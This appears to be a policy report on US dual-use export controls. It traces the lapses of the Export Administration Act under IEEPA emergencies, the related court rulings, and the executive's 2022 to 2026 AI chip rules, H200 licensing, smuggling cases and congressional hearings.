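Clinton used emergency powers to move encryption in 1996 because Congress had let the ordinary dual-use statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979 (EAA), expire. The act lapsed six times between 1983 and 2018, and presidents ran export controls without it for more than 27 years. Congress took decisions away from the executive in the satellite and computer cases, but here it left them to the executive by failing to legislate.

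### An act written to expire

Every version of the dual-use export statute from 1949 until 2018 had a sunset clause, which ended the law on a set date unless Congress renewed it. Members of Congress at first agreed about the Soviet threat, and they renewed the first version seven times between 1951 and 1965 with little change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* (2010). Disagreement grew from the late 1960s, as some members wanted more trade and others feared that looser rules would help hostile armies.

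In 1977 the Carter administration asked Congress to make the statute permanent. The House International Relations Committee refused because "such important regulatory legislation should be periodically reviewed". The committee's report, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003), added that if the statute lapsed, the president could declare an emergency and keep the regulations going under IEEPA, which Congress passed that year. Representative Jonathan Bingham had already told a hearing that year that Congress had let the export statute expire so often partly because an older emergency law was available to replace it.

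Presidents signed six emergency orders to cover the gaps. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists their dates.

| Act lapsed | Act restored or replaced | Order that continued the rules | Time without the statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1983 | By 20 December 1983 | 12444 (Reagan) | About two months |
| 30 March 1984 | 12 July 1985 | 12470 (Reagan) | 15 months |
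| 30 September 1990 | 1993 | 12730 (George H. W. Bush) | Up to three years |
| 30 June 1994 | July 1994 | 12923 (Clinton) | Five days |
| 20 August 1994 | 13 November 2000 | 12924 (Clinton) | Six years and three months |
| 20 August 2001 | 13 August 2018 | 13222 (George W. Bush) | 17 years |

The lapses total between 27 and 28 years, about 70 per cent of the time from the act's passage in September 1979 to August 2018. The total is uncertain mainly because Congress extended the act in 1993 some time before Clinton revoked the emergency order. The Congressional Research Service's history dates the first lapse to 1990 and leaves out the two under Reagan.

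### What carried on

Each president declared the act's expiry an "unusual and extraordinary threat", the finding IEEPA requires, and told the Commerce Department to keep applying its regulations. Most exporters would have noticed little change. In the 2008 fiscal year, seven years into the longest lapse, BIS reviewed 21,213 applications, approved about 85 per cent and denied about 1 per cent. The rates were the same in 2019, when BIS had a statute again.

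Officials also made large changes during the lapses. In 1991 they introduced "catch-all" controls, which require a licence for any product, listed or not, if the exporter knows that it will help build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. In 1995 Clinton issued an executive order that created the present system of interagency licence review, and Commerce reorganised its export regulations in 1996. Officials freed most computers from licensing, and applications for computer hardware fell from more than 11,000 in 1993 to 14 in 2003.

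Federal appeals courts upheld the arrangement. One ruled in 1982 that the president could keep the regulations in force through a nine-month gap in the previous export statute. Another upheld criminal convictions for offences committed in April 1985, when IEEPA was the only legal basis for the regulations.

### Penalties, police powers and secrecy

IEEPA let presidents block exports but lacked many of the 1979 act's supporting provisions. Commerce's enforcement agents lost their police powers and had to become special deputy US marshals to act as law enforcement officers, which took time and money. IEEPA did not expressly authorise the rules that discourage American companies from joining foreign boycotts of friendly countries. It also lacked the president's power under the act to keep export disputes out of court. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, told senators in 1999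 that the lapse was a diplomatic problem too, because the United States was urging Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and China to strengthen their export control laws when its own had expired.

Penalties fell too, until Congress amended IEEPA in October 2007:

| Maximum penalty | EAA | IEEPA just before the amendment | IEEPA after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | $10,000, or $100,000 under national security controls | $50,000 | $250,000 |
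| Criminal fine, individual | $250,000 | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Criminal fine, company | $1 million or five times the value of the exports | $50,000 | $1 million |

The difference mattered most for companies. For an illegal sale worth $10 million, the act allowed a criminal fine of up to $50 million, while IEEPA's limit was $50,000. After the amendment, individuals faced higher fines than under the act, and up to 20 years in prison instead of ten. A company that made a large illegal sale still risked a smaller criminal fine than under the act.

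In court, the lapses caused the most trouble over the secrecy of licence applications, which the act had protected under the same rule as today's statute. The Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold such records if another *statute* protects them, and from 1994 there was arguably no such statute.

Two Florida newspapers, the *St. Petersburg Times* and the *Tampa Tribune*, asked Commerce who had received licences to export to Cuba between 1996 and 1999. In June 2000 a federal judge in Tampa ordered the government to release the names, because the act had expired and an executive order could not replace it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Export license holders no longer secret, court holds* (2000). Congress had left the act expired for almost six years, but renewed it within months of the ruling. Representative Benjamin Gilman told the House in September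 that Commerce was defending two lawsuits over licensing records and that a renewal would help it keep the records confidential. Clinton signed the renewal on 13 November. It replaced the act's 1994 expiry date with one in August 2001, as if the act had never lapsed, so the act remained in force for only nine more months.

In January 2001 the Eleventh Circuit reversed the Tampa ruling in *Times Publishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce*. The judges reasoned that Congress had written the secrecy clause, renewed it every time it renewed the act, and authorised the president to maintain it in between. They thought it would make no sense to protect a file from early August 1994, release an identical one from September, and protect files again from November 2000.

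The second lawsuit came from the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that tracks the spread of weapons. In July 1999 it asked for records of all dual-use licence applications for China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia since the start of 1995. Commerce released only totals. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Commerce in January 2003 by two votes to one, on much the same grounds as in the Florida case.

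Judge Raymond Randolph mocked the majority's position in dissent, writing, "The statute has expired but its legislative history is good law." He pointed out that IEEPA does not mention the export act, that the 1977 committee report discussed only preserving regulations, and that a regulation is not a statute. Randolph read the text better, since the Freedom of Information Act requires a statute and the relevant one had expired, though the majority better explained what Congress expected to happen. The government won only because judges were willing to fill in what Congress had left out. In late 2014, with another secrecy case pending, Congress passed a provision confirming that the old clause protected licence files, but set it to expire after four years.

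### Why Congress could not renew the act

In 1990 both chambers agreed on a new version, but George H. W. Bush vetoed it in November, mainly because it would have required him to impose sanctions over the spread of chemical and biological weapons. On 16 November he declared a national emergency on the same subject, which let him choose the sanctions himself.

After that, no full rewrite passed both chambers for 28 years, partly because the committees had different priorities. The Banking Committee handles export controls in the Senate, and the Foreign Affairs Committee (then called International Relations) handles them in the House. House bills also went to the Armed Services Committee, where members gave more weight to military risk. The House passed a rewrite in July 1996, but the Senate Banking Committee held one hearing on it and took no further action. In 1999 the Banking Committee approved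 its own bill 20 to 0, but several senators worried about national security and the bill never reached a floor vote.

The closest attempt came in 2001. Senator Michael Enzi introduced a bill in January, the Banking Committee approved it by 19 votes to one, and the Senate passed it on 6 September by 85 to 14. The Bush administration supported it. The attacks of 11 September probably made members less willing to loosen controls, but the bill was already in trouble in the House. The International Relations Committee had attached 35 amendments to a nearly identical bill on 1 August, and the administration opposed the changes. The Armed Services Committee amended the House bill again in March 2002 and approved it by 44 votes to six, but it went no further.

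One of the main disputes was over "mass market" products. Under the Senate bill, products made in large volumes and sold to many buyers could qualify for release from control. Some members of Congress argued that this would free sensitive items on a large scale. The dispute resembles the one over Nvidia's chips, though in 2001 the Senate favored easier exports.

Later efforts were smaller. In 2004 the House put two export control provisions in its version of the defence act, including one requiring a licence to send controlled goods to any country that had passed similar goods to China. Negotiators dropped both. A 2005 bill would have revived the Export Administration Act for two years, but Congress did not consider it. In 2008 the House passed a bill on exports diverted through third countries, but the Senate did not vote on its own version.

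By then Congress had raised the penalties in IEEPA, which fixed a weakness but also removed one of the strongest practical reasons to renew the Export Administration Act.

### What changed by 2018

Congress replaced the act with ECRA on 13 August 2018. By then members of both parties were worried about China buying or stealing American technology, and they passed ECRA together with a law tightening the review of foreign investment. Earlier bills had tried to both renew and loosen controls, which split the members who cared about trade from those who cared about security. Concern about China probably narrowed that split.

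How Congress passed ECRA mattered as much. Congress included it in the annual defence act, so a reluctant committee or a crowded Senate calendar could not easily stop it. Congress had also used an annual defence act to return satellites to the president's control in 2013. In ECRA, members also gave up the 1977 position and left out an expiry date.

The emergency of 2001 continued after Congress replaced the old act. Donald Trump renewed it on 13 August 2018 because Congress "has not renewed" the old act, according to the text in Visual Compliance's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2018). The replacement became law that same day. Congress had kept three sections of the old act, which deal with sanctions on foreign companies that break multilateral export controls or help spread missiles and chemical or biological weapons. Presidents have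 cited those sections in later renewals, including the one in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2024). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2026) records another renewal, 25 years after the emergency began.

### Did the executive manage alone?

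Supporters of executive discretion can fairly say that the export control system survived without a dual-use statute for most of four decades, during which officials processed licences, rewrote regulations and won their appeals. They argue that if Congress adds so little, it can safely leave AI chips to the president.

But presidents still had authority from Congress, because IEEPA is also a statute and a congressional committee had named it for exactly this use. The executive branch also sought new legislation. Reinsch asked for a new act in 1999, and the Bush administration backed one in 2001 and sent Congress draft legislation in April 2007. In 2010 the Obama administration proposed merging the two control lists and creating a single licensing agency. Merging the lists required a new law, and Commerce and State still keep separate lists. The lapses are good evidence that officials can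 keep existing rules running under a broad delegation, but they do little to show that officials can build a new system without Congress.

Critics of the long emergency argue that it deprived Congress of its leverage. A sunset clause gives members bargaining power because the executive needs them to renew the law by a certain date, but with IEEPA available, the executive needed very little from them. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024) notes that changes in how presidents use the law have led some to question its oversight provisions. The old act's conditions also weakened. It required officials to lift a national security control if buyers could get a comparable product elsewhere, unless the president objected. During a lapse, presidents could decide how far to follow such rules, and Clinton waived this requirement for encryption.

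Oversight also became less regular. In 2002 GAO, Congress's auditor, criticised Commerce for too rarely consulting other departments when deciding which rules covered a product. Commerce referred 10 of 5,370 requests for these decisions to State and Defense in 2005, and GAO was still reporting the problem in 2008. A renewal bill every few years would have given Congress an obvious place to fix it.

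Congress still intervened when it cared enough, passing the computer law of 1997 and the satellite law of 1998 in defence acts during the same lapse. The lapses therefore weakened its routine review more than its power to act. They may also have made its interventions harder to correct. For example, the 1997 computer rules survived because the 2001 bill that would have repealed them failed.

The legal basis for the rules was only partly weak. Apart from the Tampa order, which lasted about six months, the government kept winning on the main questions. Its case was weakest on matters that IEEPA does not mention, such as secrecy and police powers. The Supreme Court's narrow reading of IEEPA in the 2026 tariff case suggests that judges might now be less willing to read such powers into the statute.

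### Expiry dates for AI chip rules

A sunset clause looks like a natural compromise for AI chips, since any threshold goes out of date and a deadline would force Congress to look at it again. The export act's history suggests that its effect would depend on what happened the day after the deadline:

| What expires | What applies next | Who gains if Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A ban in statute on selling certain chips | Commerce's permanent power to grant or refuse licences | The president |
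| Commerce's power to control chips | The same rules under an emergency order | The president |
| Commerce's power, with emergency powers also ruled out | No control | Chip sellers and Chinese buyers |
| Permission to sell certain chips | A ban | Opponents of the sales |

The 1979 act worked as in the second row, so inaction did the president little harm. A temporary ban on Blackwell sales would fall in the first row. When it ended, a president who favoured the sales could rely on Congress failing to agree, as it did for most of the period from 1990 to 2018. A divided Congress leaves the stricter policy in place only where permission to sell expires. The third row would create the greatest pressure to renew, but a missed deadline would remove the controls altogether. Congress has come closest to such pressure by accident, when the Tampa judge put licence files at risk.

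Some of the main chip bills instead set a threshold that officials cannot change for a fixed period. The *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would require Commerce to refuse licences for advanced data-centre chips to China and other named adversaries. After 30 months, Commerce could change the thresholds if it first got an interagency committee's approval and briefed two congressional committees. Had Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the freeze would have ended in June 2029, five months into the next presidential term. The ban would then continue until officials acted, so congressional deadlock would not end it. But the office of the bill's lead sponsor describes the executive as free to update the limits "as it sees fit" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2025), and Commerce could raise them until the ban covered few chips.

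Under the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), BIS would have to refuse every licence for the covered chips until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy for competing in AI, and could not change the thresholds until 24 months after that. This freeze would give an administration that wanted to sell chips a reason to write the strategy quickly. No president faced comparable pressure to obtain a new export act. Representative Brian Mast's amendment in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the same timetable. The Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which would make chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling to China, has neither an expiry date nor a freeze.

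If Congress chose a sunset, it would be more likely to meet the deadline by renewing the law in the annual defence act than in a separate bill. Another option is automatic renewal, which *Foreign Policy and Separation of Powers Jurisprudence* (Karalis, 2004) proposed for the old export act to stop its recurring lapses. Automatic renewal would have settled the secrecy lawsuits, but it would also have removed the periodic review that Congress set the deadline to ensure.

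## AI chip controls set by the executive, 2022 to 2026

Since 2018, officials have run dual-use export controls under a permanent statute that does not require them to publish draft rules for comment. Between October 2022 and December 2026, two administrations used that freedom to restrict, redefine and partly release the same few processors. The dates of these steps show how long officials took to close a gap in the rules and to undo a control.

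| Date | Decision | Time since the gap opened | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licences for powerful AI chips going to China, with a presumption of denial | No earlier chip rule | Eased for chips up to the H200's level after 1,196 days |
| 17 October 2023 | New thresholds to catch Nvidia's A800 and H800 | 344 days after Nvidia confirmed the A800 | Still the core of the chip rules |
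| 13 January 2025 | "Diffusion" rule on chip sales worldwide | No single gap | Withdrawal announced after 120 days |
| 9 April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | 540 days after the rule that the H20 was built to fit | Reversed after 96 days |
| 29 September 2025 | Entity List limits extended to majority-owned affiliates | 28 years after the first Entity List | Suspended after 42 days |
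| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents | Not a tightening | In force in December 2026 |

Officials took 344 and 540 days to close the two gaps in the chip thresholds, and 120, 96 and 42 days to reverse three controls. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a change of president explains one of the reversals. Closing a gap also takes more work, because officials have to study a new chip and write a test that covers it but not ordinary products, while a reversal needs only a decision. Even so, the executive's speed helped people who wanted looser controls at least as much as those who wanted tighter ones.

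### Chips built to fit the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on military grounds. The rule described China using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and track its citizens. Citing an "urgent need" to counter China, the bureau brought the rule into force in stages over two weeks, starting on the day of its release, and took comments afterwards.

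The control had started earlier for Nvidia. BIS can tell a single company by letter that a product now needs a licence. On 26 August 2022, 42 days before the rule, the government did this for Nvidia's A100 and H100. The Federal Register doesn't publish such letters, and the public learned of this one because Nvidia had to tell its investors.

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it both computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes a second, the speed of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia cut that speed to 400, left the chip's computing speed unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. It later made a similar change to the H100 to produce the H800, and both modified chips complied with the rule. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

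CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that BIS responded in October 2023 by dropping the data exchange test, which Nvidia had designed its Chinese products around. BIS replaced it with a test of performance density, a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of its silicon. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density was at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 would therefore need a licence if its area was less than about 270 square millimetres. Three such chips together have the same TPP as one chip rated at 4,800, and BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining smaller chips, according to Export Compliance Daily.

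The revision also required licences for exports to more countries, to make it harder to route chips through third parties. BIS gave most exporters 30 days to prepare, but six days after releasing the rule, the government told Nvidia that the new limits applied to its data-centre chips immediately.

Critics of the 2022 rule had asked for more time and more consultation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 relevant comments on it, including one from a member of Congress passing on a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad. Another commenter said BIS had not seemed ready to explain the rule. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. This is the strongest argument for letting the executive act without notice, since a statute debated in public for months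 would give buyers the same warning.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368, about half the main limit, but it reads its memory very quickly, which TPP doesn't measure. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence for China, as did any chip that matched its memory speed or its speed in exchanging data. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, officials worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion that quarter.

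The affiliates rule dealt with buyers rather than chips. For 28 years, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying through a subsidiary with a different name. From 29 September 2025, any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed entities automatically faced the same limits (BIS, Federal Register, 2025). Officials added up the listed owners' shares, so a joint venture owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another was covered.

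### How officials undid controls

The Biden administration released the diffusion rule a week before it left office. The rule let 18 close partners buy chips largely without limits, set quotas for most other countries and kept the presumption of denial for China. It also covered some model weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement staff to ignore it, arguing that the rule would stifle innovation and harm relations with the countries it treated as second-tier. The law firm ArentFox Schiff worried that autumn that the rule might still remain in the regulations. Companies never had to follow its main provisions, so there is no evidence of whether it would have worked.

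The government informally imposed the H20 control in April 2025 and informally reversed it that summer, publishing neither action in the Federal Register. Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government had assured it of licences. The government issued the first ones in August, with the understanding that it would receive 15 per cent of the sales revenue.

By contrast, the changes to the affiliates rule are fully documented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the pause on 30 October 2025, 31 days after the rule took effect, according to ECTI's *BIS Imposes One-Year Suspension of the "Affiliates Rule"*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 and scheduled it to return automatically a year later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the return to January 2027. An automatic return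 to stricter controls gives little protection when the same officials can postpone it by rule on the day it is due.

The executive openly loosened its control on the H200. Under the January 2026 rule, exporters qualify for case-by-case review if they certify that sales to China won't delay any American order and that the buyer will screen its own customers. They must also list remote users with ties to China and seven other places. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets the testing laboratory check only a sample of chips from each batch.

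The easing covers only exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau. An application to send H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, so on paper a Chinese company now has a better chance of getting the chips at home than abroad. BIS may have wanted to discourage the use of third countries to get around the controls.

### Why decisions changed

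BIS publicly gave security reasons for tightening the controls, and those reasons fit what the rules did. The reasons for loosening the controls are harder to establish because officials did not always state them in the rules.

The role of trade talks with Beijing is best documented for the affiliates rule. Ten days after the rule took effect, China announced new limits on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. BIS suspended the rule after Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea, where China agreed to suspend those limits, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. China also agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths and several other minerals, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs reported. In its notice, BIS promised only to keep evaluating the security interests at stake. Bessent's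 announcement explains the suspension better than the notice does.

The two countries repeated the exchange in November 2026. Their officials held a trade call on Friday the 6th, and the following Monday each side extended its suspensions by two months, as Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* in the state-run Global Times. The call was probably not the only cause, because BIS docket numbers normally begin with a date, and the one on this extension points to 27 October, ten days before the call. The suspension of a measure that BIS had adopted to close a gap in security controls is now extended for the same short periods as the suspensions of tariffs and port fees.

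Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20's return was connected to talks over rare earth magnets. The H200's link to trade talks is less direct. ABC News reported that Trump said he and Xi had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips at the October summit, and Trump approved H200 sales less than six weeks later. No published agreement mentions the H200.

Lobbying is documented, but its effect must mostly be inferred. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House four days before Nvidia announced the H20's return. Fortune (2025) reported that he met Trump again on 3 December 2025 and separately met Republican senators. Five days later Trump approved the H200. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Huang said that he and Trump had discussed export controls, declined to give details, and said that China would not accept degraded chips. The timing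 suggests that lobbying had an effect, but access to the president did not always work. In April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The press reported that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 as a result, but on the same day the government told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath to House members on 2 December 2026 that a senior Commerce official had asked him to help work out the conditions under which Chinese companies could buy H200 chips. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), which cites the transcript, reports that Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers and put their edits into a proposal for Washington. Agencies often consult companies on technical rules, and BIS has standing committees for this, but here the parties that the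 conditions were meant to restrain helped draft them, while the public had no chance to comment. An ordinary notice-and-comment process would have shown everyone else what those parties asked for.

Revenue was another motive. *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, a lawyers' analysis published by JD Supra, describes the January rules as part of a strategy to spread American technology while giving the government a direct financial benefit. The government earns a quarter of the price when its own department judges a sale safe, which gives it an incentive to approve sales. Whether the law allows this charge is disputed.

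In a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, questioned whether Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been lobbying senators to kill bills that would keep advanced chips from China's military. Nvidia has clearly tried to influence the policy, but no public evidence shows that it obtained any decision by improper means.

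### The administration's case

Officials defend the H200 decision as a security measure. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in its press release that allowing the sales under conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Officials argue that Chinese developers who build on American chips and software remain dependent on them, while a ban leaves the market to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Lutnick had made the same argument for the H20. Huang also told senators that America is best served if the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

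The administration also claims to be strict where it matters. White House spokesman Kush Desai called its controls "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and criticised the Biden administration for letting critical technologies flow abroad. There is some support for this. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips still face a presumption of denial in China, and the Trump administration was the first to restrict the H20 and wrote the affiliates rule. But it reversed the H20 restriction within months, and the affiliates rule, its broadest control on Chinese buyers, has been in force for six weeks of the last fourteen months.

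Kessler's argument conflicts with the one BIS made in 2022, and which one holds depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep American companies ahead in AI, an older chip becomes safer to sell as newer ones arrive, and a fixed threshold is a mistake. If the aim is to keep computing power away from weapons designers, an older chip remains just as useful for simulating a nuclear explosion after Americans have a better one. BIS argued from the second aim in 2022. In January 2026 it emphasised American leadership, and relied on customer checks and end-use rules to keep the chips from the Chinese military.

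By the autumn of 2026, neither the benefits nor the dangers of the H200 sales had appeared on any significant scale. When BIS released its rule, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, was already saying that China was rejecting the chip, as Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. The government granted licences in May, but Roll Call reported that H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Few Chinese developers can have become dependent on American chips through these sales.

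### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Limits on chips matter only if sellers, buyers and inspectors enforce them. On the same day in December 2025 that Trump announced the H200 approval, the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a smuggling operation that had handled H200s (Reuters, 2025). The two actions were legally consistent, because exporting the chips without a licence was still a crime, but Warren worried that Trump might silence his own prosecutors.

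Prosecutors have also charged three employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, including one of its co-founders. These charges are allegations until a court decides them. 3DTested's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* reports that Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks then wrote to Lutnick, asking him to act against the diversion of chips. They argued that available reporting contradicted Huang's assurances that there was none. Members of both parties were thus asking the executive to use powers it already had.

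The main dispute in late 2026 concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia systems. Press reports suggested that its chips might have reached China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating. His belief is weak evidence because he had an undisclosed personal relationship with the company's former head. Nvidia is still investigating Megaspeed affiliates that it learned of only through recent reporting, so diversion is neither proven nor ruled out.

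The affiliates rule only partly addresses this kind of problem. It covers subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List, so it would not cover an unlisted trader with no listed owner. A buyer can also legally rent computing power in another country, since an export rule that applies to the hardware does not automatically apply to whoever uses it.

BIS relies heavily on companies to find out who their customers are, and Nvidia's compliance arrangements looked weak. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded from two days of interviews that the company "had no real person in charge" of export compliance. Huang had pointed to Teter as the person in charge, and Teter had said that it wasn't really him, according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, compared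 Nvidia's controls to those of a video game chip maker. *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Mast also said Teter's account "absolutely" contradicted Huang's. Nvidia maintained that Teter's testimony built on Huang's. The company has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on export controls.

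Teter also testified that he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the H200s had gone. The 1997 computer law required Commerce to inspect every fast computer after delivery. The January 2026 rule instead relies on what exporters and buyers certify, and BIS commits to confirming those statements by any methods it considers appropriate.

### Staff and waiting times

BIS has few staff for this work, and an export control decided in a day can take months to administer. In fiscal 2023 the bureau took an average of 38 days to process a licence application. By August 2025 thousands of applications were waiting, and a US official told reporters that the backlog was the longest in more than 30 years. Applicants do not get a licence automatically when Commerce is slow to decide.

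The same happened with the H200. BIS changed the rule 38 days after Trump announced the sales, but the government took at least another 106 days to grant the licences, in May. Some of that time may have been spent negotiating terms rather than processing paperwork. An agency's ability to change policy in a day does little for exporters if they then wait months for licences.

Congress is partly responsible, because it sets the bureau's budget. The administration asked for a large increase for fiscal 2026, mostly for enforcement. More inspectors would help whether Congress or the executive sets the controls, since a statutory ban also needs enforcement. As in the satellite case, some of the harm that exporters blame on the rules may come from understaffing at the bureau.

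### The hearing of 3 December 2026

Three days after Trump's H200 announcement, Warren called for Huang and Lutnick to testify. Huang declined to appear at a public hearing in June 2026. He testified 357 days after Warren's request, for nearly four hours, and only after the Megaspeed reports caused a scandal. Congress can compel witnesses, but only if a committee's majority wants to. Until the autumn of 2026, the Republican majority had little reason to embarrass its own president over chip policy.

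*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that, early in the hearing, Huang told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Huang said the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers and those makers had supplied data centres and cloud companies. Asked about companies that rent out computing power, he said the ultimate users were hard to identify because "they're not my customers", and he called knowing the end user "a real problem for the world".

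Huang also testified that Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence, which helps verify a chip's identity and location, though some customers and countries might refuse it. In his written statement, he acknowledged that no company alone could stop smuggling. That is a reasonable argument for a larger government role, though it also shifts responsibility away from Nvidia.

Huang's answers about law enforcement were more surprising. Asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, he replied, "Not that I recall," according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He said that, to his knowledge, no law enforcement agency had asked him to preserve or hand over records. Yet he told senators when he had learned of a government investigation into Megaspeed. A Justice Department official said the same day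 that there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That statement carries less weight if nobody had yet questioned Huang, though investigators might have good reasons to examine a buyer before talking to the supplier.

The hearing also showed how close the regulator and the company had become. Huang testified that Trump had phoned him twice during his brief absence from the job in November, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Neither the calls nor the offer is evidence that the White House influenced a licence, but they make it harder for outsiders to trust that officials judge Nvidia's applications at arm's length.

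Senators learned almost nothing new about the Commerce Department, whose officials made the decisions. Republican senator Thom Tillis said that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had agreed to appear on 17 December and then indicated that he would not. Tillis said this had led to "two more holds for Commerce positions". A hold is a senator's objection that delays a nomination. The committee then authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to come, and Lutnick wrote online that he would attend. Holds and subpoenas give individual senators and committees some influence that no president can veto, but blocking Commerce nominees can also leave the department short of people to run export controls.

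In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott asked whether companies could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", and Warren asked why the government had let Huang put profits first. Either concern could justify a new statute, but Scott's is about Nvidia's compliance, while Warren's is also about the executive's judgement. A law that took licensing decisions away from Commerce would address Warren's concern but do little to reduce smuggling.

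### No second system to compare

Congress has not run its own system of chip controls alongside the executive's, so nobody can observe how it would have handled the same problems. A statute might have kept the H200 out of China, but it might equally have taken longer to deal with the A800. If Congress had written the October 2022 thresholds into law and frozen them for 30 months, as the SAFE Chips Act would freeze its own, the freeze would have lasted until April 2025. The A800 could have stayed on sale all that time, depending on the law's wording. If the law had set only minimum restrictions, BIS could still have added stricter ones within the year, as it did.

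The public also can't see which Chinese companies applied for H200s, what Defense or State advised, or what information intelligence officials had about the chips' likely uses, because those records are secret. Trump may have had information that justified the approval, or advisers may have warned him against it. Congressional committees can request the licence files, but unless they publish what they find, outsiders can judge the decisions only by their timing and by what the people involved choose to say.

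The record also covers only two presidents, each dealing with a fast-moving technology and a powerful rival. Biden's officials tightened the rules but left one gap open for most of a year. Trump's officials tightened them twice, backed off twice and then approved a stronger chip than the ones they had first restricted. Some of that difference comes from the two presidents' views of trade with China, and a Congress that shared Trump's view could have made the same choices by statute.

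## Bills to give Congress a say over AI chip licences

Members of Congress have drafted their own system of chip controls, but none of it had become law by early December 2026. The bills set out what officials would have to do and when, but they don't show how willingly officials would comply or how often Congress would object. The best evidence on both questions is the record of arms sales, which Congress has reviewed under a similar procedure since 1976.

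### The GAIN AI Act

The first attempt to put chip export rules in a defence bill would have regulated sellers without giving Congress a say over individual licences. On 4 September 2025 Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed adding a chip rule to the defence act for fiscal 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). Makers of advanced AI chips would have had to offer them to American firms before selling them to China and other "countries of concern". The proposal came from the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. Banks's act would also have made sellers fill outstanding American orders first and stopped them from offering foreign buyers better prices, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*.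 The Senate passed the defence bill containing it by 77 votes to 20.

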